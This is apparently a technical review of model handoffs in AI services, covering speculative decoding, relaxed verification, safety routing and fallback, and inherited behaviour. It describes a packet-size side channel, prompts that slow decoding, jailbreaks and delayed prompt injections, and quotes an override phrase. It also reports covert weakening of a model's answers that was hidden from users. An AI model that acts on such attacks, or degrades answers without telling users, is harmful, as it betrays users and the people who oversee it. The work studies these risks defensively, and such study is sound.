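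Kadadekar acknowledges that the algorithm predicts the identical outputs seen at temperature zero. The test adds evidence that version 0.19 of vLLM implements the algorithm correctly, even with a draft model trained to do harm. It covers only temperature zero, and a fault in the handling of probabilities would be more likely to show at ordinary temperatures. A run with a 70-billion-parameter target has no matching run without a draft model. For a single pair and task, the test could reliably detect only changes of at least about 7 to 8 percentage points, and two of the targets refused almost everything, so their results were not very informative. Separately, switching to a number format with coarser rounding altered between a third and two thirds of the outputs, though no safety score moved by more than 2.7 points. Changing the number format may therefore alter far more text than adding a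 draft model.

### What the speed of a reply reveals

The draft's effect on speed reveals information. Many services send a reply to the user as they generate it, one packet of data per round. Encryption hides the words in a packet but not its size, and a bigger packet means the system accepted more drafted tokens.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) showed in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* that someone watching the network, such as a dishonest internet provider, can use this to work out what a user asked. They took 50 questions a patient might ask a medical chatbot, recorded the packet sizes of several replies to each, and trained a classifier on the patterns. At a low temperature of 0.3, the classifier identified the question behind a new reply in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on which of four drafting methods the service used. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time. At temperature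 1, accuracy fell to 24% for the least exposed method but stayed at nearly 100% for the most exposed.

The attack is weaker when the watcher doesn't know the exact questions, but it still threatens patients' privacy. A classifier trained on stand-in questions about common diseases recovered the disease or symptom 20% to 40% of the time. Padding every packet to the same size almost stops the leak but makes the packets 230 times as large. Sending tokens in bigger batches adds little overhead but cuts the attack's accuracy by half at most.

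The operator can also use this information to improve safety. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) use a small model with extra safety training to draft for a larger one. They count how many of every seven drafted tokens the larger model accepts. On harmful requests the count is low, particularly at the start, because the small model begins to refuse while the large one begins to comply. The system then gives the small model more influence over the next tokens. Because this method deliberately lets the small model change the output, the guarantee of exact verification no longer applies.

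An attacker can also target the system's speed. *Mistletoe* (2026) describes altered prompts that make the system reject most drafted tokens while leaving the reply largely the same, so the operator pays for a draft model and gets little speedup from it.

### Letting some mismatches through

Each rejection wastes computation, so operators have a reason to reject less often. Leviathan and colleagues proposed the first relaxed rule themselves. They multiply the draft's probability by a number l between 0 and 1, which raises the acceptance probability to min(1, q(x)/(l × p(x))). No token can appear with more than 1/l times the probability the checking model gives it. On a translation task, the speed-up grew from 2.5 times with the exact rule to 3.1 times at l = 0.5 and 5 times at l = 0.1.

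This guarantee limits how much a token's probability can rise, but not how far it can fall. At l = 0.5, the medicine system accepts "take" with probability min(1, 0.4/0.35) = 1. It also accepts "not" every time, so the output follows the draft. The probability of "take" rises from 0.4 to 0.7, within the promised limit of 0.8, and the probability of "not" falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Leviathan and colleagues note the lack of a lower limit and worry that the text may become less varied. The more serious safety concern is with refusals and warnings, where a missing word can cause the harm.

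Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that adds a constant to the ratio instead, accepting a token with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x) + ε). With ε = 0.1, the system accepts a drafted "take" with probability 0.571 + 0.1 = 0.671. The draft model proposes "take" 70% of the time, so the word now appears with probability 0.7 × 0.671 = 0.47 instead of 0.40, and the probability of "not" falls to 0.53.

The added constant limits the damage at each token. Imagine running the exact and the relaxed system side by side with the same random numbers. They differ only when the relaxed one accepts a token that the exact one rejects. For any drafted token x, the chance of that is at most ε. Averaged over everything the draft might propose, it is at most

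Σ p(x) × ε = ε,

because the draft's probabilities add up to 1. When both systems reject, they draw the replacement from the same distribution r. So they part ways in at most a share ε of cases, and no event can become more than ε likelier or less likely. The total variation distance between the output and the target is therefore at most 0.1 here. The actual distance is 0.07, since only the 70% of cases where the draft proposes "take" are affected.

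The multiplying rule never accepts a word to which the target assigns zero probability, but the adding rule accepts such a word 10% of the time when the draft proposes it. Even at temperature zero, when the target gives "not" a probability of 1 and "take" a probability of 0, the adding rule still accepts "take" from the draft 10% of the time. Even with a limit of 0.1 per token, deviations can accumulate over a 300-token reply.

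### How much the target's safety survives

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the broadest measurement of relaxed verification so far, comparing six methods. The first is the adding rule. The second relies on the draft model's confidence, the third decides at each step which model to trust, and the fourth accepts a token when the two models' distributions are similar enough. The fifth accepts mismatches where the target model's confidence is low, and the sixth accepts the target's second choice when it nearly ties with the first. The team tested each method at a range of settings from cautious to aggressive, mostly at temperature zero.

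Both pairs had a target model of 8 billion parameters. The draft model was a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters in one pair and a Llama model of 1 billion in the other. The security tests used 200 jailbreaks and 200 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model is meant to process, such as "ignore your task and do this instead". The usefulness tests used 164 programming problems and 200 school mathematics problems.

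Their measure puts the draft model's score at 0% and the target's at 100%, and reports how far along that scale the combined system lands:

(system's score − draft's score) / (target's score − draft's score).

| Target performance kept | Qwen, exact | Qwen, relaxed | Llama, exact | Llama, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 102% | 78% | 91% | 68% |
| Resisting prompt injection | 92% | 70% | 98% | 76% |
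| Programming | 95% | 87% | 93% | 81% |
| School mathematics | 100% | 93% | 98% | 92% |

The values in the exact verification columns should all be 100%, apart from rounding. They range from 91% to 102%, which suggests that a gap of several points on these tests means little by itself. But relaxed verification lost 22 to 24 points more than exact verification on every security test, and only 6 to 12 points more on the useful tasks.

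In raw scores, 10.5% of the jailbreaks succeeded against the Qwen target alone, and about 26% succeeded against the relaxed systems at 78% on the scale. Over the same settings, accuracy in mathematics fell from 93% to about 90%. An operator who looked only at the mathematics would see a small and perhaps acceptable loss, and would not learn that jailbreaks now worked more than twice as often.

The average speeds make trading safety for speed look worse, because most of the extra speed came from prompts where the small model tended to comply and the large one to refuse. With the Qwen pair, exact verification sped up mathematics by 1.81 times and relaxed verification by 1.82. On jailbreaks, the figures were 1.05 and 1.54. Exact verification spends time on those prompts rejecting the small model's words, and those rejections protect the system. The averages also hide large differences between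 methods. The method that accepts only near-tied second choices kept 99% of the Qwen target's resistance to jailbreaks but gained little speed on those prompts, while the one that decides step by step which model to trust kept 57%.

### Why the first few tokens matter most

A deviation does harm only if the token matters. Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula. Let TVₜ be the largest total variation distance between the system's and the target's distributions at token t, and let Iₜ be the largest difference that the choice of token t can make to the expected final score if the target writes the rest. Then the average score changes by at most

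TV₁ × I₁ + TV₂ × I₂ + … + TV_T × I_T,

where T is the number of tokens in the reply. In "Do not take this with alcohol", the second token has a very large I and "this" has almost none. The same deviation is dangerous at one place and harmless at the other.

Zhang and colleagues estimated I by taking the target's most likely candidate tokens at a given position, having the target finish the reply several times from each, and comparing the average scores. On the security tests, nearly all the sensitivity was in the first few tokens. On mathematics and programming, it was spread through the reply, since a mistake in any step can make the answer wrong. The deviations were also largest at the start, so on the security tests both factors peak there.

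The cause is how companies train models to refuse. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier findings that safety training works mainly through opening words such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". A model whose reply already starts with "Sure" tends to comply. If a relaxed check lets a small model's "Sure" through, the target model continues from a prefix it would rarely have written itself. The harmful sentences that follow can then pass even a strict check, because the target now rates them as likely.

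Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the exact rule to the first tokens of a reply and the relaxed rule to the rest. Checking just the first token exactly raised the Qwen pair's resistance to jailbreaks from 78% of the scale to 105%, and its resistance to prompt injection from 70% to 81%. For the Llama pair, checking one token exactly raised resistance to jailbreaks only from 68% to 72%, while checking four raised it to about 100%. The average speed hardly changed in any of these cases. With a much larger Llama target of 70 billion parameters, resistance to jailbreaks was still at 69% when one token was checked exactly.

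An obvious attack on this defence is to delay the harmful part. Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 prompt injections that first make the model repeat the original question, which takes it past a strict opening of 12 tokens. The Qwen target alone resisted 62.5% of these, the relaxed systems 41.5% and the systems with a strict opening 60.5%. The results for Llama were similar. Zhang and colleagues think an opening in the target's own style leads the two models to disagree more later, so even the relaxed rule rejects more of the draft. The results are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of delay, and an attacker who knew the length of the strict opening could try others.

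### Why two tests of relaxed acceptance disagree

Kadadekar also tested "typical acceptance", a setting described as relaxed, and found no loss of safety. In each of the three pairs, at most 4 of the 953 answers changed score. Zhang and colleagues found large losses, although both tests ran at temperature zero.

The main reason is almost certainly that the tests used different acceptance rules. In Kadadekar's test, "typical acceptance" was a vLLM option called "probabilistic". In *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*, a proposed correction to vLLM's code, bedeks (2026) writes that this option should use the draft model's real probabilities in the accept-or-reject test, which is a form of exact verification. Kadadekar also explains that at temperature zero both settings accept almost only the target's first choice, so there was hardly any relaxation to measure. The rules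 that Zhang and colleagues tested accept some other tokens even at temperature zero.

The prompts and models differed as well. Many of Kadadekar's safety prompts were blunt requests that the targets were nearly certain to refuse, so a small push was unlikely to change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues used four collections of jailbreaks and added prompt injections. Their targets were 8 to 13 times the size of the drafts, compared with 2 to 3 times in Kadadekar's test, and a larger gap leaves more room for the two models to disagree. Zhang and colleagues also averaged over aggressive settings that a careful operator might never choose.

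A developer has to ask a service's operator for the acceptance rule and its threshold to know which of the two results applies, because the target model has the same name under either rule. Zhang and colleagues list vLLM and two other common serving programs as supporting relaxed verification.

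## Response-level handoff in deployed assistants

A handoff between replies is the easiest kind to disclose, because a single model writes each reply and the service can identify it with one label. OpenAI twice introduced such handoffs without labeling the affected replies. Anthropic labeled its handoffs, but at first it also weakened some answers without telling the users who received them.

### How a service picks the model

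Before a reply begins, the router chooses which model will write all of it. It reads the new message, usually with the conversation so far, and estimates whether a cheap, fast model can handle the question or a slower one is needed.

A safety classifier is a model that checks text for signs of a dangerous request. It can flag a request before the reply begins, or flag the reply while the main model is writing it. The service may then refuse or have a second model answer instead, which is called a fallback.

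OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage classifier. A fast first model checks whether a text is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model reasons about the text and classifies it as low-risk, harmful, or "high-risk dual use". Dual-use techniques, such as scanning huge numbers of computers for weaknesses, are useful to both attackers and defenders. OpenAI sends some of the high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

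OpenAI tuned the system to catch as many dangerous requests as possible and accepted many false alarms. On a set of deliberately difficult user prompts, the second stage caught 77.8% of those it should have flagged, but 62.9% of the prompts it flagged were false alarms. About 76% of the model's own replies that it flagged were also false alarms. Everyday requests are probably easier to judge but much less often dangerous, so the share of false alarms in real use could be higher or lower. Not every flag leads to a switch, but people whose harmless requests go to a weaker model can object only if they know about the switch.

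### ChatGPT in August and September 2025

The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August 2025 was a group of models with a router that chose among them, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Many users took it for a single model, although OpenAI had publicly disclosed the design at launch. Its announcement described the router, and the system card (a long document on a model's abilities and safety) listed the variants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a fix for the "very confusing mess" of the old model menu.

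Users couldn't learn from those documents which variant had written a particular answer, which they needed to know when an answer was disappointing. Some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing and brought back GPT-4o, the main earlier model, for pro users. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman that the router might sometimes split one question between models and join their answers, which would explain contradictions within a reply. Outsiders, including specialists, had no way to confirm this.

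In September, OpenAI also began testing model switches for safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the test in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could pass a single message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

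Users got no notice when a switch happened, according to The Decoder. Users identified a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, and apparently a second one for prompts about possibly illegal acts. A user known as Lex found that harmless personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Turley presented the routing as something OpenAI had mentioned before, but The Decoder notes that the earlier post described it as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category.

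Disclosure on request doesn't work well when a router chooses a model for each message. It doesn't help users who never suspect a switch, because they won't ask, and it can mislead users who do. Suppose a user writes about a painful divorce and gets an oddly stiff reply from the safety model. The user asks, "Which model is this?" The router handles that question as a new message and may send it to the default model, which truthfully gives its own name. The user then wrongly concludes that no switch took place. Given what Lex found, asking about the model might even cause a switch.

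### Codex in February 2026

Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. GPT-5.3-Codex, dated 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) says that requests with signs of elevated cyber risk may go to GPT-5.2. A companion post, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), describes an identity check for people who do security work. It says, less specifically, that the safeguards might affect these users.

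A programmer using Codex could easily miss all of this. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), posted on Hacker News on 12 February, a paying subscriber reported that Codex had worked normally in the morning but became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a response. Someone later commented in the thread that the problem returned even after the identity check.

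In a forum discussion of the launch, also titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user passed on an unsourced statement that OpenAI was already planning to notify users in every version of Codex. The same user complained that false alarms were locking people out of the model.

A change to the Codex code titled *Add per-turn notice when a request is downgraded to a fallback model* added the notice. Codex now compares the model reported by the server with the one the user requested. If they differ, it shows a warning that explains the switch to GPT-5.2 and directs the user to the identity check. The comparison also works when the model changes partway through a reply.

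On 17 February, another change, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, made the same information available to other software built on Codex. Each notification contains the requested model, the replacement, the reason, and identifiers for the conversation and the turn. The only reason listed was high-risk cyber activity, but the developers designed the format to allow others, such as managing server capacity.

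The first notices were sometimes false. According to the release notes for OpenAI's *Codex*, version 0.104.0 reduces false downgrade alerts by reading the model's name from the response's header (the technical information sent before the content) instead of its body. The subscriber's log entry of 12 February came from the body, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A real switch is still the most likely explanation, because the subscriber noticed the change in speed before checking any log, and OpenAI's documents describe the same switch.

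OpenAI responds differently when it detects suspicious activity in its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. It may suspend access to the model and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". The error interrupts the work, but developers can't mistake it for an answer from the model they asked for.

### Claude Fable 5 since June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a fallback that users could see. Classifiers checked every request for offensive hacking, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide published the same day, recommends having an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the blocked requests. According to the guide, Anthropic made the checks deliberately cautious so that it could release Fable's abilities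 in all other areas sooner.

The current help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, also covers the later versions 5.1 and 5.2. When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers in the same conversation. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced AI models, and Opus 4.8 answers those about hacking. Neither answers attempts to extract the original model's reasoning.

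Users can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until they rewrite the message or choose a weaker model. If they leave switching on, the conversation stays with Opus after a switch, but they can select Fable again at any time. Fable may then fall back again because the blocked request is still part of the conversation.

A user may not be able to tell from the label what caused the switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A student who uploads a folder of lecture notes may trigger the biology classifier with a page they have never opened.

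Fallback is off by default for developers, so a blocked request returns a refusal. If a developer turns fallback on, their software receives the name of the model that answered, but users see only what the developer chooses to show them. For example, a travel company could build a chatbot on Fable 5 and never tell its users that Opus answers some of their requests.

Developers can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the type of refusal. Anthropic can change its recommendations over time, which it presents as a convenience because developers don't have to maintain a list. But unless a company names the model itself, it may test its product with one fallback model and later get answers from another without having changed any code.

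### Weaker answers from the same model

One restriction on Fable 5 was invisible to users. On requests about developing advanced AI models, such as building the systems that train them, the model still answered, but Anthropic had deliberately made its answers weaker. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the system card, which called the restriction "not visible to the user" and mentioned "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". The disclosure was one paragraph in the 319-page card. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

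Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes this in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* as a switch to a less capable model. But the words Goldman quotes refer to limits on Claude's own effectiveness, and neither article identifies a second model. On that evidence, this was hidden degradation of one model rather than a hidden handoff to another.

Both give the user a worse answer than the requested model could have given, but exposing them takes different records. The Codex subscriber found a different model's name in a log, whereas a researcher who got a weakened answer from Fable 5 would have found "claude-fable-5", which was accurate but didn't reveal the weakening. An authorship record could likewise attribute every token correctly to Fable 5 without showing that Anthropic had held the model back. To catch degradation, the record would also have to include any intervention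 on the model.

Anthropic restricted this kind of work partly because its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. It argued that enforcing the ban through the model "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the restriction also protects an American and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Without the restriction, a rival country could use Claude to get more performance from its own chips.

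Some critics objected to the secrecy, arguing that a tool should either do what its user asks or make clear that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect a monopoly.

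Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hampering everyone else's, so the technology would still advance and power would become more concentrated. He proposed instead that the leading lab agree not to use its top model for AI research and that everyone else have access to it. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about researchers who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

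Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy within about a day. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would be told the reason. The developer documentation reflects the change. Bricken and colleagues' guide of 9 June lists three types of refusal, and Anthropic's guide of 16 June adds a fourth for the development of AI models. The restriction itself remained, so Howard's and Neyshabur's objections still apply.

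The case for secrecy was weak even by Anthropic's own reasoning, because Anthropic had announced the restriction in a public document. Hiding a restriction might stop a rule-breaker from rewording a blocked request until it passes, but a well-funded rival could read the document and compare Fable's answers with another model's. The people most likely to be fooled were ordinary researchers who hadn't read it. They might have concluded that Fable was bad at the task, or trusted a poor answer and built on it.

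### A reply with two authors

Most chat services stream replies as the model writes them, so a classifier may intervene after the user has already read half the answer.

Suppose a company's help desk runs on Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. An employee asks how a famous computer worm spread and how the office can protect itself. Fable writes 120 tokens about the worm's history, and a classifier stops it as it starts on the software flaw that the worm exploited. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its current guide for developers, describes what happens in such a case:

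1. The stream opens with an event that gives the model as Fable 5.
2. Fable's 120 tokens arrive, and the employee reads them.
3. The classifier blocks the rest. The server closes the unfinished piece of text but doesn't withdraw it.
4. The server sends a marker called a fallback block. It contains the model that stopped, the model that takes over, and the trigger, which here is a refusal in the category "cyber".
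5. Opus 4.8 receives the employee's request and Fable's partial text, and continues from there. Say it writes 180 tokens on protecting the office.
6. The last part of the stream includes a usage record with an entry for each model.

Opus receives only the text of Fable's reply. Any reasoning or unfinished tool calls from Fable stay in the developer's copy, so Opus continues an explanation without access to that reasoning.

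The model name at the top of the response is misleading because the server sent it in step 1, before anyone knew a switch would happen, and can't change it afterward. Software that saves this name will attribute all 300 tokens to Fable, although Opus wrote 60% of them, including all the advice on protection. Replacing the name with "Opus 4.8" at the end wouldn't fix this, because a single field can't describe a reply with two authors.

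The marker shows where the authorship changes, but it contains no text, so the employee sees it only if the developer displays it. It is easily lost. Sample code by Bricken and colleagues, for example, joins all the text in the reply into one string and prints a single model name in front. A developer who copied this code would show the employee an answer that appears to come from one model.

Whether a reply is written by two models or one can depend on whether the help desk streams it. If the help desk waits for the whole answer instead, the server leaves out Fable's 120 tokens, and Opus answers without seeing them. The employee then gets a reply written entirely by Opus, with the marker at the start and the right name at the top. The usage record still shows that Fable produced 120 tokens, but the developer never sees that text.

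Developers who handle refusals themselves can also pass the partial text to the second model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* includes sample code that uses this method when the refusal allows it. Bricken and colleagues note that developers normally can't write the opening of Opus 4.8's reply. There is an exception when a Fable reply is blocked partway through, so that Opus can continue from where Fable stopped.

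The 16 June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* already described the same sequence for streamed replies. At that time, the marker contained only the names of the two models. Anthropic has since added the trigger to the marker, so a developer can tell from it whether the switch concerned hacking or biology.

The June documents give conflicting accounts of what happens when a block comes before any text. According to Bricken and colleagues, the retry in a stream is then invisible and produces no marker. According to both versions of the developer guide, the stream opens with the fallback model's name and the marker comes first in the reply. A developer who relied on the 9 June guide might not have looked for a marker that was there.

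### Later replies with no marker

After a fallback, the server records which model answered and sends the next message in the conversation to that model, without trying Fable first. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids running Fable only to have the classifier block it again, since the flagged text is still in the conversation.

The server keeps this decision for about an hour. To recognise the conversation later, it stores a hash, a short code computed from the conversation so far, and checks for a match. It doesn't store the messages themselves for this purpose. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the routing will hold, so Fable may return at any point.

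Replies that come straight from the fallback model contain no marker, even though the employee's software requested Fable and got Opus. The marker records the point in the text where one model declined and another took over. In these replies no model declined, and Opus wrote the whole text.

| In a streamed reply | Model named at the start | Marker | Usage record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block before any text | Fallback model | First item in the reply | Both models, with no output from the first |
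| Block partway through | Requested model | Between the two models' texts | Both models, each with output |
| Later reply sent straight to the fallback model | Fallback model | None | Fallback model only |

Neither the model name at the start of a reply nor the marker is enough on its own to find every fallback. Suppose a conversation has ten replies within an hour, and a classifier blocks the third partway through. If later replies stay routed to Opus, it writes the end of the third reply and all of the next seven, so eight replies contain its text. A developer who counts markers finds only the third, because the later replies have none. Checking the names instead turns up only the last seven, since the third reply starts with the original model's name.

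In June, sticky routing applied only to non-streamed replies. In streamed conversations, Fable ran again on every turn, and each new block produced a new marker. Anthropic has since extended sticky routing to streamed replies, so unmarked replies now occur in the format that most chat services use.

The reason for the switch is also missing from later replies, because it is part of the marker, which appears only in the third. Someone who reviews only the ninth reply can see that Opus answered a request meant for Fable, but has to go back to the third to learn that a question about a worm caused the switch.

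### What the usage record adds

The usage record, which Anthropic calls `usage.iterations`, lists every attempt to answer a request, with the model used and the number of tokens it read and wrote. An attempt by the requested model has the type "message", and one by a fallback model has the type "fallback_message". In the example, the record would show 120 output tokens for Fable and 180 for Opus. For the later replies it would show a single fallback entry, so a developer can recognise them. Bricken and colleagues recommend the record as the reliable check for every reply.

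A fallback entry shows only that the second model ran. If Opus refuses too, the record still contains the entry even though the reply is a refusal, so developers also have to check why the reply ended.

The response also has a simpler token count at the top, which covers only the attempt that produced the returned message. A developer who read only that count would see 180 output tokens and miss Fable's 120. Anthropic charges for both attempts, each at its own model's rate. Because Anthropic bills the customer from the detailed record, both have a reason to keep it accurate.

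In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output. It now charges for them when the classifier flags biology, AI development or the extraction of reasoning. The charge is meant to discourage mass attempts to get around its safeguards, and Anthropic limits it to the types of refusal where it measures few false alarms.

The usage record doesn't show where in the reply the switch happened or why, and the marker doesn't show how much each model wrote. A complete account of a mixed reply needs the usage record, the marker, and the text.

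Researchers who test AI models have the same difficulty. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how the institute's testing program, Inspect, handles these cases. For each fallback, Inspect stores the requested model, the model that answered, the number of requests involved, and Anthropic's usage record. When a request goes straight to the fallback model, Inspect stores an empty list of handoffs, so a researcher can tell that Opus answered even though no model declined on that turn.

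On a hacking test with fallback turned on, some of the score reported for "Fable 5" may come from Opus 4.8's answers. With fallback turned off, Inspect by default scores the task as it stands after a refusal, which typically gives zero, the same score as if the model had tried and failed. The score can hide a handoff in the first case and a refusal in the second, which would give a wrong idea of what Fable can do. Inspect can avoid the false zeros by reporting a refusal as an error.

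### When one subagent falls back

An agent often divides a job among subagents, each of which makes its own requests to a model. Bricken and colleagues explain that a fallback applies only to the agent whose request the classifier blocked, while the others stay on Fable 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works the same way.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to review its computer security. One subagent checks the password rules, another reads the staff training material, and a third examines a suspicious program found on a laptop. The hacking classifier blocks the third, and Opus 4.8 finishes that subagent's task. The main agent, still running on Fable, combines the three results into a report.

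The response that contains the final report correctly names Fable 5, which wrote the report. It does not show that a different model, Opus, examined the suspicious program, though that examination may be the part of the work the hospital most needs to trust. The markers and usage records for the examination are in the subagent's own responses. If the developer kept only the final response, nobody can later tell from it that Opus took part.

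Turning fallback on for the main agent doesn't turn it on for subagents. According to the current developer guide, the setting doesn't carry over to requests made while a tool is running, so developers have to add it to each one. If they forget, a subagent can get a refusal instead of an answer from Opus. The server returns that refusal as a successful response (HTTP 200), so a monitoring system that watches only for errors won't detect it. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert for when the two counts diverge.

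## What the second model takes over from the first

After a switch, the second model has the first model's replies in its context. If those replies change what the second model writes, a label can correctly name it as the writer but leave out the first model's influence.

### Handing over only the last reply

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured this influence with nine models, including several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model, A, wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, and a different model, B, wrote that one. They compared the result with the same conversation when B wrote all the replies. The switch effect is the average difference in score:

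Δ(A→B) = average of [score(A→B) − score(B→B)].

B writes the last reply in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the history. A positive number means B did better after A's replies than after its own.

The team ran 200 conversations from each of two tests. In CoQA, a model reads a passage and answers ten questions about it, some of which make sense only given earlier answers. The score is the word overlap between the last answer and a reference answer. In Multi-IF, the user adds requirements over three turns, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and the conversation counts as a success only if the model has met all of them by the end.

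Handing over one reply changed the success rate on Multi-IF by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The order of the two models mattered a great deal:

| Early replies by | Last reply by | Switch effect | With the roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +13.1 points | −3.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +9.6 points | −7.6 points |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | −6.1 points | −0.5 points |

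Nine models make 72 ordered pairs. The effect was statistically significant at the 95% level for 18 of them (25%) on Multi-IF and 16 (22%) on CoQA. Chance alone would produce three or four on each test. The −3.5 and −0.5 in the table were not significant. Sixteen of the 18 significant effects on Multi-IF were improvements, and in 13 of those the last model was GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a switch often helps, at least on this test, though some of the benefit may come from the first model having met the early requirements itself, since that also counts towards the score.

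The effects on CoQA were smaller, at most about 4 points either way, but harder to explain, because the passage stays in the conversation and B can always reread it. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 73.0 after GPT-5-nano's answers and 77.4 after its own. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the last model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled, for instance on which person "she" refers to, and follows them instead of checking the passage. A user would then see a wrong answer from DeepSeek caused by GPT-5-nano's misreading.

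Most of the variation comes from two properties of the individual models. The team fitted the formula

Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + error,

where μ is the overall average, α_A is the influence of A's text on whichever model follows, and β_B is B's susceptibility to text that it didn't write. This explains 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. An operator with nine models can therefore get a fair idea of the risk from 18 numbers instead of 72.

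A model's susceptibility to its predecessors has to be measured again for each kind of work. Between CoQA and Multi-IF, the correlation was about 0.6 for a model's influence on its successors but only about 0.2 for its susceptibility. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained from most other models' histories on CoQA but lost 7.6 points on Multi-IF when it took over from GPT-5-nano. Khraishi and colleagues recommend logging which model wrote each turn and replaying old conversations through a new model before switching to it.

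### Habits that survive a switch

These tests use short conversations. In longer work, the history also contains many examples of how the first model approaches tasks. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the second model copies this approach.

The experiments used three kinds of task, each split into a series of sessions that build on one another. In the shopping task, an agent buys six products, one per session, which have to be compatible and fit a shared budget. In the travel task, the agent adds one traveller at a time to a group trip, with requests such as joining another traveller for dinner. In the search task, the agent answers a chain of questions leading to a difficult final one. The model changed once, after about a quarter, half or three quarters of the sessions.

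Choi and colleagues used three pairs of models: Qwen3.5 4B with Qwen3.5 27B, Qwen3.5 4B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5 27B with Gemma 4 31B. They couldn't include current Claude, GPT or Gemini models because those don't expose their raw reasoning.

A model generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history and worse after inheriting a weaker one's. The size of the change correlated strongly (0.93) with the gap between the two models. In the shopping task, the small Qwen model gained about 35 points from the large one's history.

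One explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer early mistakes and so leaves an easier job. To control for this, Choi and colleagues looked only at cases where the two histories matched in success or failure on every earlier session. The changes became smaller, but the correlation was still 0.91. The control is imperfect because two agents can fail the same session by buying different wrong products, which may leave the next session easier for one than for the other.

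They then measured habits directly. For any countable feature of a model's behaviour, let v_X be its average when the first model, X, works alone, v_Y its average when the second model, Y, works alone, and v_X→Y its average when Y continues from X's history. The normalised shift is

π = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y).

π is 0 if Y behaves as it does on its own and 1 if Y behaves like X. For example, the small Qwen model normally writes 3.82 words per product search and the large one writes 8.18. With the large model's history, the small one wrote about 7.92, which gives π = (7.92 − 3.82)/(8.18 − 3.82) = 0.94.

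The effect in the other direction matters more for oversight, because a capable model picks up the habits of a weaker one. The last column of this table follows from the shifts that Choi and colleagues published:

| In the shopping task | Small model alone | Large model alone | Large model continuing from the small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search | 3.8 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Steps whose reasoning mentions the budget | 46% | 60% | 48% |
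| Steps whose reasoning mentions checking | 25% | 32% | 25% |
| Sessions that end without a purchase | 17% | 1% | 14% |

The large model left without buying anything in 1% of sessions when it worked alone, and in about 14% after a handoff from the small model. An operator who had tested only the large model would expect the lower rate. The figures on checking are less precise because they count words such as "verify" and "make sure", and a model can check something without using them.

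Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts don't prove that copied habits caused the changes in score. A weaker model's history also doesn't always do harm. On a physics set with only 20 series of problems, DeepSeek solved 52.7% after the small Qwen model's history and 44.9% after its own. The software cut off DeepSeek's reasoning at the length limit in 15.2% of sessions with its own history and 6.3% with Qwen's, so the small model's example may have made DeepSeek less likely to reason for too long.

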